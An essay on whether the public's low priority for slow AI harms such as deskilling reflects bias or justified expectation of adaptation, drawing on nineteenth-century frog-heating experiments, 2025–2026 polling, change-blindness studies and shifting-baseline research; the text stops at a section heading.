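# Is low public concern about gradual AI harms a bias or a reasonable expectation of adaptation?

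## The question, and what real frogs do in slowly heated water

Some of the harms expected from artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive slowly. Workers would lose skills, firms would come to depend on systems they cannot check, and human influence over large decisions would shrink. In a hypothetical case, a claims handler at an insurance company starts using an AI system to draft difficult letters. A few months later the system also summarises the files, and by the following year it proposes the decisions, which the handler mostly approves. The change in any one month is too small to seem worth mentioning. After three years the handler can no longer judge a disputed claim without help, but is not especially worried about it.

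That calm could be a mistake. The loss is real, and a person who lost the same skill overnight would be alarmed. On this reading, spreading the loss over thirty-six months only hid it. The calm could also be roughly correct. The skill may matter less than it used to, the employer can add checks if errors start to show, and a person who worried about every slow change at work would worry all the time and to little purpose. The dispute over public attitudes to slow AI harms is the same disagreement applied to a whole society, and discussing it requires a few terms that people often confuse.

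### Terms and the two views

A *gradual harm* is one that builds up through many small steps, none of which stands out as an event. The handler's fading judgment is a gradual harm, unlike a breach that exposes every customer's file in a single night.

*Concern* means how bad or how likely people say a harm is when asked about it. *Salience* means how readily they think of it unprompted and how high they rank it among other problems. The handler might tell a pollster that losing skills to AI is a serious problem, but name rents and hospital waiting lists when asked an open question about the country's troubles. That is high concern with low salience. A survey that measures only one can mislead readers about the other.

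A *bias* is a systematic error in which concern stays too low or too high, given the harm and the chance that someone will correct it. One handler's misjudgment is not a bias in this sense, but it is a bias if most handlers in that position err in the same direction. The definition includes the chance of correction because it can greatly change how much concern is warranted. Suppose a harm would do 100 units of damage if nobody acted, and a correction would prevent 80 of them. The expected damage is 28 units if the chance of correction is 90 percent, and 92 if it is 10 percent. Two people who agree on how bad the uncorrected harm would be can therefore differ more than threefold on how much concern it deserves.

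*Adaptation* is a change in behaviour, technology or institutions that reduces the harm. If the insurer has its staff decide one claim in ten unaided, and their judgment recovers, the insurer has adapted. *Normalization* occurs when people stop finding a condition unusual even though it harms them as much as before. The insurer's staff might instead come to think it ordinary that none of them can decide a hard claim alone. Complaints die down in both cases, so a fall in concern is not enough by itself to tell which has happened.

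*Reversibility* is how fully people can undo a harm once they recognize it, and how hard that is to do. The handler could perhaps regain the lost judgment with six months of practice. If the company has meanwhile dismissed everyone who could teach the work, regaining it will be much harder, and the handler may never fully recover it.

The bias view holds that people systematically worry too little about gradual harms because each step looks small compared with the one before. On this view, calm about slow AI harms is a warning sign, since the harm may become hard to repair before anyone reacts. The adaptation view holds that slow change rightly alarms people less because it leaves time to notice a problem, learn about it and correct it. Low concern then reflects a fair estimate of how such problems usually go, and the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks AI will be different.

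### Frogs in nineteenth-century laboratories

People usually illustrate the bias view with the story of the boiling frog. A frog that lands in boiling water leaps out, but a frog in cool water that is slowly heated stays there until it dies. Speakers have told the story about détente with the Soviet Union, climate change and the erosion of civil liberties, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and, separately, Liu and colleagues have applied it to AI. The reply that real frogs jump out is now nearly as familiar as the story, and there are experiments behind both.

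Friedrich Goltz, a German physiologist, wanted to know whether an animal's soul sits only in the brain or partly in the spinal cord, as a colleague had proposed. He published this line of work in 1869 as *Beiträge zur Lehre von den Functionen der Nervencentren des Frosches*, a book on the frog's nerve centres. He heated the frogs' water from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes, or almost 4 °C a minute, which was quick by later standards. Frogs without a brain stayed where they were. According to an old description reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Will a Frog Actually Allow Itself to be Boiled Alive*, a popular history article, intact frogs showed unease from 25 °C, struggled harder and harder to get out, failed, and died rigid at 42 °C.

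Three years later a medical student at Jena tried much slower heating. Experimenters already knew that a motor nerve, which drives a muscle, does not fire if a stimulus grows slowly enough from a very small value, and that they could even destroy the nerve this way without causing a twitch. Heinzmann (1872), in *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven*, asked whether sensory nerves behave the same way, so that an animal might die of heat without one defensive movement.

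The early trials used frogs without a functioning brain, hung so that one leg dipped into the water. In one trial, the water rose from 23 to 38.6 °C over 80 minutes, and the immersed leg went stiff without moving. When Heinzmann then lowered the other leg into the water, it reacted vigorously. The second leg was a good control because it belonged to the same animal and differed mainly in how suddenly it was exposed to the heat.

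Intact frogs were much harder to test. The first hung from a hook through the jaw, and a second clutched at the hook and tried to pull off the rubber cap over its head. Heinzmann then hung a frog painlessly under the forelegs. It kept still, as he wanted, but he worried that hanging had tired it out. So he set the next animals on moss in a glass basin, behind a cardboard screen with peepholes, where they were free to jump away. One sat there for 95 minutes while the water warmed from about 23 to 39 °C, and went into heat rigor, a fatal stiffening of the muscles. Another did the same as the water warmed from 21 to 37.8 °C in 86 minutes. The water in these two trials warmed by 0.17 to 0.20 °C a minute, roughly a twentieth of Goltz's rate. Every trial faster than about 0.3 °C a minute failed.

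These trials prove less than they first seem to, because of how Heinzmann chose which ones to count. Very many attempts with intact frogs failed before any succeeded, and he blamed the failures on slamming doors, falling objects and the animals' own whims. In one of a parallel set of cooling trials, a frog tried to escape at −4 °C although Heinzmann could find no disturbance. He concluded that it must have made one of the voluntary movements that so often spoiled experiments that were well under way, but a sceptic would say it was escaping the cold. He also doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the trials show that an intact frog can sit still through fatal warming, but not how often one does.

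Heinzmann himself noticed a second problem with the heating trials. When he plunged a frog's leg straight into warm water, it jerked only if the water was at about 36 to 38 °C, and slow heating made the muscles rigid at around 37 °C. A frog that sat still up to that point had therefore passed through hardly any temperatures that would have made it move even if the heat had been sudden. This problem doesn't affect the cooling trials. Sudden cold made a leg jerk at about the freezing point, but intact frogs that he cooled slowly sat still until between −4 and −6 °C. The cooling trials are therefore stronger evidence for his thesis than the better-known heating trials, though he didn't count the failures in those either.

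Carl Fratscher, also in Germany, heated frogs even more slowly in 1875. He placed two unharmed frogs two-thirds under water, which he warmed from 20 to 38 °C in 2 hours 16 minutes for one and from 20.3 to 36.5 °C in 2 hours 19 minutes for the other. Both stayed put until they stopped breathing. In a third trial, he warmed a frog from 21 to 25 °C in 31 minutes, then turned up the flame and warmed it from 26 to 29 °C in five. It became very agitated and tried to get out, at temperatures the other two had sat through. This suggests that the pace of heating made the difference, though the evidence is from a single animal.

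William Sedgwick, working at Johns Hopkins University in the 1880s, proposed that the conflicting results came from different heating rates. Even a normal frog does not move if the water warms slowly enough, but it will move if the water warms faster, though still slowly enough for a fair observer to call it gradual. Goltz had heated the water about twenty times as fast as the student at Jena. This did not entirely settle the matter, because Sedgwick also acknowledged, according to Today I Found Out, that other physiologists of the time had seen frogs struggle at 25 °C however slowly they warmed them.

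The word "boiled" owes much to a textbook, though nobody in this literature boiled a live frog. In *The New Psychology*, Scripture (1897) wrote that "a live frog can actually be boiled without a movement" if the heating is slow enough. As proof he gave an experiment in which the water warmed by 0.002 °C a second and the frog was dead after 2½ hours. At that rate, the water would have warmed by only 18 °C in that time (9,000 seconds × 0.002). If it started at 20 °C, as Fratscher's did, it would have reached 38 °C, about the temperature of a warm bath. Bringing it to the boil would have taken more than eight and a half hours longer.

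### The modern correction, and how far it reaches

Modern biologists mostly reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a University of Oklahoma zoologist who studied how amphibians cope with heat, called it entirely incorrect in 2002. In the standard laboratory test, the water warms by about 2 °F (1.1 °C) a minute, and the frog becomes increasingly active and eventually jumps out if it can. Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive, metaphors be damned* presents this as disproving the myth. Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist, said in 1995 that the story is also wrong about a frog dropped into boiling water, which would die rather than jump out.

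The correction often goes further than the evidence for it. Baird (2012), in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety*, writes that a frog will try to leave "no matter how slowly" the temperature rises. Hutchison's description cannot support that, because at 1.1 °C a minute the water warms more than five times as fast as it did in the basin at Jena, and much faster than the pace at which the Jena trials began to fail. The nineteenth-century results would also lead one to expect a frog to jump when water warms that fast. Today I Found Out notes that none of the modern critics has repeated the old experiments, because colleagues would now disapprove of slowly heating frogs to death.

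Better evidence against the story comes from research on how animals will fare in a warming climate. Biologists measure the "voluntary thermal maximum", the body temperature at which an animal chooses to leave a place that is heating up. *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use*, a study of two South American frogs, describes the procedure. The experimenter puts a fully hydrated frog with a fine temperature probe into a metal box, warms the box while keeping it no more than 5 or 6 °C hotter than the frog, and records the frog's temperature when it pushes past the movable lid.

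Estefany Guevara-Molina, Fernando Gomes and Agustín Camacho ran such a test on young bullfrogs and published the results in 2020. All fifteen of the normally hydrated animals left the box, at an average of 35.9 °C. The frogs warmed at 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute, and the rate did not affect the temperature at which they left. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Warkentin (2025), in *Heat-Induced Hatching*, found something similar in the embryos of red-eyed treefrogs, which can hatch early and drop into the pond when their eggs get too hot. They warmed 28 clutches in Panama, with the heater set high for some and low for others. Embryos in dried-out clutches hatched at lower temperatures than embryos in wet ones, and the heater setting made no difference.

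| Experiment | Warming, °C per minute | What the animals did |
|---|---|---|
| Goltz, intact frogs in water | about 3.9 | Agitated from 25 °C, unable to get out |
| Hutchison's account, frogs in water | about 1.1 | Grew active, then jumped |
| Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, hydrated bullfrogs in a dry box | 0.17 to 0.87 | All left, at 35.9 °C on average |
| Heinzmann, intact frogs in water (counted trials) | 0.17 to 0.20 | Sat still until rigid, at about 38 °C |
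| Fratscher, unharmed frogs in water | 0.12 to 0.13 | Sat still until they stopped breathing |

The most slowly heated bullfrogs warmed at about the same rate as the frogs at Jena, but they still left. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the species, the age of the animals and the surroundings all differed, and nobody seems to have tested a modern frog at Fratscher's pace. But it is evidence that a healthy frog with an easy way out will probably leave at any rate of warming it is likely to encounter. The 1870s finding that frogs stayed still looks fragile, since getting it took silence, patience and many discarded trials.

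### Alarm at a level and alarm at a change

The bullfrogs left at about 36 °C whether they had got there quickly or slowly, so they were responding to the temperature, *T*, passing a fixed threshold. The frog in the story responds only when the rate of warming, d*T*/d*t*, passes a threshold. It would jump out after a sudden rise of a few degrees but would stay at any temperature if the water warmed slowly enough. A real animal can respond to both, as Fratscher's third frog suggests.

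People certainly have senses that depend on the rate of change. Heinzmann tried the method on himself, with two fingers in a glass of mercury while his professor controlled the heat from behind a screen. He didn't notice a rise from 35.8 to 37.1 °C over seven minutes, but he immediately felt a further, sudden rise of 1.2 degrees. Some other volunteers thought the mercury was cooling when it was warming. The mercury never came near a temperature that could hurt, so the trials don't show whether people would keep their fingers in it long enough to be burned.

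Slow change is not always harder to notice, either. Scripture reports an experiment in which thirteen people felt a 5-gram weight on a finger grow heavier at five different speeds, and signalled when they were sure of the increase. At the fastest speed they signalled after an increase of 12.1 grams, and at the slowest after only 3.2. Part of that gap must be reaction time, since a fast-growing weight adds several grams while a person is deciding. Scripture supposed that the pattern would reverse at even slower speeds, where the change might go on indefinitely without anyone feeling it. He wrote the general problem as *D* = *f*(*r*, d*i*/d*t*), where *D* is the smallest change a person notices, *r* is the starting level, and d*i*/d*t* is how fast the intensity *i* is changing. He did not specify the function, and he wondered how far such experiments could be taken with human beings.

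None of this tells us about public concern, because fingers and frogs react to what touches them now, while people can read a thermometer, keep records, compare themselves with their parents, and pay someone to watch for a problem they cannot feel. A society might have poor instincts about slow change but good statistics, or the reverse. The frog experiments do help us ask a more exact question than whether people "notice": when a gradual harm reaches a level that would have alarmed people had it arrived overnight, does it alarm them then? Both views allow for a claims handler who is calm in the third month, when little has been lost. The bias view predicts that the handler will be just as calm in the third year. The adaptation view predicts that at some point, perhaps when the system is down and a disputed claim is waiting, the handler or the employer will recognize the size of the loss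 and do something about it.

An animal that responds to the temperature level can still respond too late. The threshold Heinzmann measured for a sudden dip was almost exactly the temperature at which the muscles seize, which left very little margin between the temperature that first prompts a jump and the one that makes jumping impossible. The bullfrog experiment also had a second group of fifteen frogs, which the researchers had severely dehydrated beforehand. Eight of them never left the box and died in it, though the lid was as easy to move as before.

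## How worried the public is about slow AI harms

Pollsters have asked the public about AI many times since 2025, mostly in the United States, and the answers depend heavily on the form of the question. Between about four and seven in ten Americans expect a slow harm when the pollster names it, but almost nobody mentions technology in response to an open-ended question about the country's biggest problem.

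### Answers to direct questions

The questions closest to the handler's case come from Pew Research Center, which draws its survey panel from randomly chosen home addresses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at thinking creatively, forming meaningful relationships and solving problems. For creative thinking, 53 percent said worse and 16 percent said better. For relationships, 50 percent said worse and 5 percent said better, and for solving problems, 38 percent said worse and 29 percent said better. The survey measured trust only indirectly. About three-quarters said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, and 53 percent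 had little or no confidence that they could.

Job loss worries even more people, though the share falls when the question is about their own household or job. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that 53 percent of 4,531 adults surveyed the same month feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete.

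That decline need not be an error. If AI removed one job in five, everybody could correctly expect fewer jobs while four workers in five correctly expected to keep theirs. In an August 2025 poll, Reuters (2025) found 71 percent of Americans concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently". This finding bears more directly on the dispute, because people who worry about *permanent* joblessness are worrying that the labour market will not adapt.

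A similar gap between society and self appears in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent a positive one. For themselves personally, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. When Pew asked about chatbots and people's own creativity, the balance reversed: 21 percent of adults said chatbots helped it and 11 percent said they hurt it. (About half of adults don't use chatbots at all.)

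Many Americans think AI will make people in general less creative, but relatively few who use it think it has made them less creative. A supporter of the bias view would say these users resemble the claims handler. But people may know their own case better than everyone else's, and those who expect chatbots to harm them may avoid using them. The two questions also differ, since one was about AI's future effects and the other was about what chatbots do now. Adults under 30 are an exception, as they are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as that chatbots help it.

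### Reasons in people's own words

A direct question can prompt a worry that respondents did not already have. Pew's June 2025 survey partly avoids this problem because respondents also rated the risks of AI for society and explained their ratings in their own words. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57 percent rated the risks as high or very high. The most common main reason in that group, at 27 percent, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. The next most common were damage to accurate information (18 percent), doubts about whether people can control AI (17 percent), and crime and other malicious uses (11 percent). One teacher listed curiosity, problem-solving and creativity among the traits that AI is "slowly taking over from us".

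This result is some evidence against a simple version of the bias view. If people overlooked slow harms, crime, which gives news reports specific victims and dates, should have ranked above fading skills. But only about 15 percent of all adults (27 percent of 57 percent) gave the fading-skills answer. The same questionnaire also asked about creativity and relationships, and if those questions came first, they may have suggested the answer to some people.

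### Where AI ranks among other problems

But few Americans seem to consider AI the country's most important problem. Gallup regularly asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", including in its July 2026 survey (Gallup, 2026). Its results have no separate category for AI. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1 percent or less in every month from April to October 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

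This number is weak evidence that Americans are unconcerned about AI. Unemployment also got only 1 percent in October, and few would conclude that Americans don't care about losing their jobs. Someone who fears that AI will take work away may answer "jobs" or "the economy", and Gallup would then count the answer under that category. Gallup also asked about "today", while Pew asked about the next 20 years, so a person can consistently expect serious harm from AI by 2046 and still name the cost of living as the main problem now.

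More people choose AI as an important issue when a pollster lists it as an option, but other issues still rank higher. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote and let them choose several. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85 percent chose the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. That 35 percent is high for an issue that few people name in the open question, but it is about half the share that chose health care.

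People react more strongly to AI when it takes the form of a local data centre. In September 2026, 72 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 21 percent supported one, according to the same article. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that interviews at the polls in November also found large majorities against local data centres. Unlike a gradual loss of skill, a data centre has an address, a planning application and a construction start date. This stronger reaction fits the bias view, though people may also object to noise and electricity bills, which have little to do with AI itself.

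### What has changed since 2024

| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 51% in 2024 | 52% in June 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
| Workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete (Saad) | 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | 62% in 2024 | 67% in February 2026 |
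| Worried about the increased use of AI (Reuters) | 68% in 2023 | 73% in June 2026 |

General unease about AI has hardly changed in two years, while worry about jobs has clearly grown. In Pew's longer series, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of that since. Meanwhile, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026.

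Overall concern rose sharply after a conspicuous event, then stayed level while AI use more than doubled. Normalization would produce that pattern, but so would people forming their views in 2023 and seeing no reason to change them. Among adults under 30, however, concern rose gradually from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

Headlines about surging anxiety deserve some caution. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent between August and September. The margin of error was 3 points, and Reuters and Ipsos had been asking the question only since March. The overall negative lean of public opinion is much less doubtful. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with random samples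 and different wordings, and found more negative than positive views in every one.

### Which AI risks move people

The gap between concern and salience extends beyond the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Yet respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

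These figures appear in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues try to explain the low ranking and change it. They argue that warnings about human extinction have failed to mobilize the public, partly for psychological reasons such as the wish to avoid thinking about death, and they recommend talking about jobs and children instead. The authors work in risk communication, two of them at Seismic, and want the public to demand regulation, so they have a reason to look for messages that work. But they also write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their main finding went against their own experience.

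An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Repeated choices show how strongly people prefer one message to another. Simple ratings often hide this because people rate everything highly. Jobs was the most compelling theme, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

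Job losses easily beat extinction by AI in this test, even though job losses would probably build up over years and many people picture extinction as a sudden catastrophe. This is only limited evidence against the bias view, because the two themes differ in much more than speed. Losing a job is also familiar, close and easy to believe in, and the test cannot separate the effects of those qualities from the effect of speed. It also measured which messages people found compelling, not what they did afterwards. The sample was not random either, since the authors found respondents through commercial online panels and used quotas to balance them. Roser left out polls of people who had signed themselves up, citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its random panel, 3 percent agreed.

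Other evidence in the paper favours the bias view. In focus groups on the theme of children, participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of earlier years, and rose only when the press covered such deaths in late August 2025. Dependence on a chatbot can grow for months without anyone outside the family noticing, and public attention followed the deaths rather than this slower harm.

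Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to comparing a catastrophic harm with an everyday one. In September 2026, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The 20-point difference doesn't show that people fear the catastrophe more, because a person can be "somewhat concerned" about a remote possibility but has to weigh benefits against harms to answer the question about daily life. The survival question also doesn't specify whether the threat would be gradual or sudden. None of these surveys includes the comparison relevant to the dispute, which is between the same harm happening slowly and happening quickly.

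### Concern without priority

People in the countries polled here are concerned about slow AI harms, contrary to the question's premise, but they do not treat AI as one of the most urgent problems. The dispute is therefore better understood as one about priority and action. A high level of concern in answer to a direct question does not refute the bias view, since telling a pollster that AI will make people less creative requires no effort or sacrifice. The low ranking is not proof of bias either. People had a war and rising household costs to think about in 2026, and they may have ranked the problems correctly.

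These figures are also a problem for the adaptation view. If people give slow harms low priority because they expect someone to correct them, they should have some faith in whoever would do it. But two-thirds of Americans lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 74 percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most Americans do want correction. Eighty-six percent support making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

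Perhaps the public's expectation of adaptation rests on what individuals can do for themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues found in their focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, because they often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. That would explain how someone can worry about AI, distrust the institutions in charge of it, and still vote based on the price of food. But retraining does little about harms such as weaker public trust or shrinking human influence over large decisions.

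## The case that people underweight slow harms

Most Americans expect AI to erode jobs, skills or relationships, yet few treat it as an urgent problem. On the bias view, this is because urgency comes largely from surprise, and slow harms seldom surprise anyone. People overlook much of the damage as it happens, and when they do notice, they compare the present with a recent past in which much of it had already occurred. Some harms accumulate in the meantime, so a late response has more to repair. Researchers have tested parts of this argument on cartoons, weather, share prices and jars of pennies, but rarely on AI, so the argument's strength depends heavily on how far their results apply to public opinion about AI.

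### Changes that people watch and do not see

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in a scene. Experimenters usually produce it with a distraction, such as a brief blank screen at the moment of the change. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) studied slow changes with no such distraction. They made 20-second videos from cartoon pictures, in which one large coloured object or surface near the middle, such as a car, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. Each video also contained one to three quick changes, such as a rocket tilting the other way within a second. Viewers knew that the picture might change and were told to look for changes, and afterwards they described any they had seen.

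In one experiment, 82 people watched five of these videos each. Only three people noticed a slow change, and each noticed just one, for a detection rate of 0.7%, compared with 58% for the quick changes.

The researchers tested several other explanations for why people missed the slow changes. Nearly 80 percent noticed yellow turning quickly to orange in three pictures where nobody had noticed the slow version, so the colours were not simply too alike. To check whether viewers were looking at the wrong part of the screen, the researchers added a mark that drew their eyes to the centre at the start and end, and one person in 50 noticed a slow change. When they removed the quick changes, which might have been distracting, the number rose only to four people in 58.

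The rate of 0.007 overstates the effect, however, because the researchers chose videos from an earlier experiment in which nobody had noticed the slow change in those videos. That experiment had 55 videos and 923 viewers. Across all 55 videos, viewers reported 12 percent of the slow changes and 44 percent of the quick ones, so they caught quick changes nearly four times as often, compared with eighty times as often in the chosen videos. They did better when the two colours were far apart, and about a quarter of them noticed blue turning to yellow.

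Even a fourfold difference may not carry over to public opinion, since people form their views of AI over much longer than 16 seconds. The viewers also had no stake in the colour of a cartoon car and no copy of the opening frame. Anyone who saw the first and last frames side by side would spot the difference at once, and societies can make some comparisons of this kind because they keep exam results, payroll records and old case files. Knowing what to look for also helps. The volunteers in Scripture's experiment were waiting for a weight to grow heavier, and they detected slow increases well.

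But the claims handler from the hypothetical insurance company is in much the same position as Frey's viewers. Nobody at the company told the handler to watch for changes in unaided judgment, and nobody kept a sample of it from the first year. The experiment is a reasonable warning about harms like this, where no one has recorded the starting point. It is less relevant to employment, which governments measure every month.

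### A normal that moves

People who have no record of the past usually compare the present with their own sense of what is normal. If that sense follows recent experience, it becomes a *shifting baseline*, a standard that moves along with the change it is supposed to measure. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how fast this baseline moves for weather.

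The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from known places in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to find the ones about weather. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. Some places and seasons had warmed a good deal since then and others had not, so the researchers could test whether people who had lived with an unusual temperature for years talked about it less than people who were new to it.

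In already cold weeks, people at first commented more on the weather when the temperature was 3 °C below the old average, but this effect had disappeared in places where the same cold had recurred for more than five years running. From this decline, Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but the estimates for heat were less precise, so the evidence is firmer for cold, as it was with the frogs at Jena.

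People may have stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had adapted, for example by buying heaters or air conditioners, or only because they had come to see the extremes as normal. A count of weather tweets cannot distinguish the two explanations, so Moore and colleagues needed a second measure that would fall only if the harm itself had become smaller. They used the mood of tweets that did *not* mention the weather, scored by the balance of positive and negative language. They left out weather tweets because complaints about the heat would naturally decline as people stopped mentioning it. Extreme cold and humid heat both made the remaining tweets more negative, and still did so after five to ten years of repeated exposure, when the temperatures no longer drew comment. The researchers concluded that people had normalized the extremes without adapting to them.

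The same test would work for other gradual harms. It needs separate measures of how much people remark on a problem and how much damage it does. If both fall, people have adapted, and if only the remarks fall, they have normalized the problem. For example, an insurer could count staff complaints about losing their judgment and also have staff decide a sample of old claims without the AI system. If complaints faded while unaided decisions kept getting worse, staff would have normalized the loss.

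#### What mood leaves out

The test uses mood to measure damage, and mood is a rough measure. A person with air conditioning at home may still be irritable on a hot walk to work, yet be much less likely to die in a heatwave. Adaptation that saved lives could therefore leave the mood of tweets unchanged. The hot-weather result also comes only from weeks when the humidity was above 80 percent. Without that restriction, the effect of heat on weather tweets was smaller and the estimates were much less certain. Moore and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Humidity makes heat harder to bear, and the restriction removes hot states such as Texas and Arizona, where many homes have air conditioning. If the second reason is right, the analysis left out some of the places where adaptation had probably gone furthest.

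With AI, mood could mislead in the opposite direction. Extreme heat is unpleasant, but losing a skill to a helpful system may not feel bad, and may even feel like relief. Measuring mood would miss the harm to a cheerful handler who can no longer judge a claim. Anyone applying the method to AI would need direct measures of harm, such as performance without assistance.

Yotam Ophir, a science communication researcher quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, objects that the study's results describe how Twitter users talk about weather on Twitter, and that these users tend to be "young, highly educated, and urban." How much people talk about the weather is also closer to a measure of salience than of concern. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change was related to how unusual recent weather had been by the moving standard, but they present this as an initial result. Their study is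 therefore better evidence about why people stop talking about a slow problem than about whether they think it matters. That fits the surveys on AI, which found high concern and low salience.

Baselines can also shift between generations, because young people never saw the earlier conditions. The review *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* gathers many cases. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought water had become dirtier and scarcer was over 70 percent lower among younger generations than older ones. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers listed over 80 percent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies in the review found a much weaker pattern or almost none. The review also warns about illusions of memory, which matter here because old people may recall the past as better than it was. There is separate evidence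 that people see decline too readily.

Age could matter more for AI than for weather. A claims handler who joins the insurer after the AI system arrives has no earlier skill to miss, and may think it normal that nobody in the office can decide a hard claim alone.

### How a moving baseline can silence an alarm

A little arithmetic shows why the bias view makes so much of baselines. Suppose that a harm starts at zero and grows by *g* units a year, so that after *t* years it has reached *gt*. Suppose also that people regard the level of five years ago as normal. From the fifth year onwards, the departure that they feel is

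*gt* − *g*(*t* − 5) = 5*g*.

The time *t* has dropped out. The harm keeps growing, but the felt departure stays at 5*g* for good.

If people become alarmed when the departure they feel reaches 10, a harm that grows by 1 a year never alarms them, because they never feel more than 5. A harm that grows by 3 a year alarms them in the fourth year. If they compared each harm with its original level instead, both would alarm them, the slower one in year ten and the faster one in year four.

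| Year | Harm growing by 1 a year | Felt departure | Harm growing by 3 a year | Felt departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 (alarm) |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 150 | 15 |

After 50 years the slower harm is more than four times as large as the faster one was when it caused alarm, and people are still calm. More generally, if the threshold is *A* and people remember *m* years back, a steadily growing harm causes alarm only when its growth rate *g* is at least *A*/*m*. With a threshold of 10 and a five-year memory, that is 2 units a year. A harm that grows more slowly can reach any size without causing alarm. Doubling the memory to ten years halves the minimum rate to 1 unit a year, which is one reason to keep good long-term records.

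For weather, five years is a plausible average age for the memories that form people's baseline. Moore and colleagues define the baseline as a weighted average of the temperatures two to eight years back, which would give an average age of five years if each year counted equally. Because people give extra weight to years two to four, the true average age is somewhat lower, and so the departure they feel from the baseline is somewhat smaller.

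The researchers then applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of the rest of this century under high emissions. The projected warming of the United States is very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. In 26 percent of years, the weather would be cooler than people expected.

The result depends on the harm growing in a straight line. If a harm starts at 1 and doubles every five years, its level five years ago is always half its present level, so the felt departure keeps growing too. An alarm that goes off when the harm itself reaches 10 would sound in year 17. The moving-baseline alarm would sound in year 22, when the harm reached 20. That five-year delay could still be harmful, but when a harm accelerates, the moving baseline delays the alarm and doesn't prevent it. Nobody yet knows how the slow harms from AI will grow.

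The calculation also assumes that people have no fixed reference point, but they often do. The bullfrogs left their box at about 36 °C however fast it had warmed. A household notices when it cannot pay the rent, even if its income has been slipping for a decade, and a patient notices pain. The tweets suggest that people can use a fixed and a moving reference point at once, since whether they talked about the temperature depended on a moving standard while their mood kept responding to the temperature itself. The bias view is therefore strongest for harms that never reach a fixed limit in anyone's daily life. Weaker trust and shrinking human influence over large decisions are more plausible examples than unemployment.

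### The lake and the temperature curve

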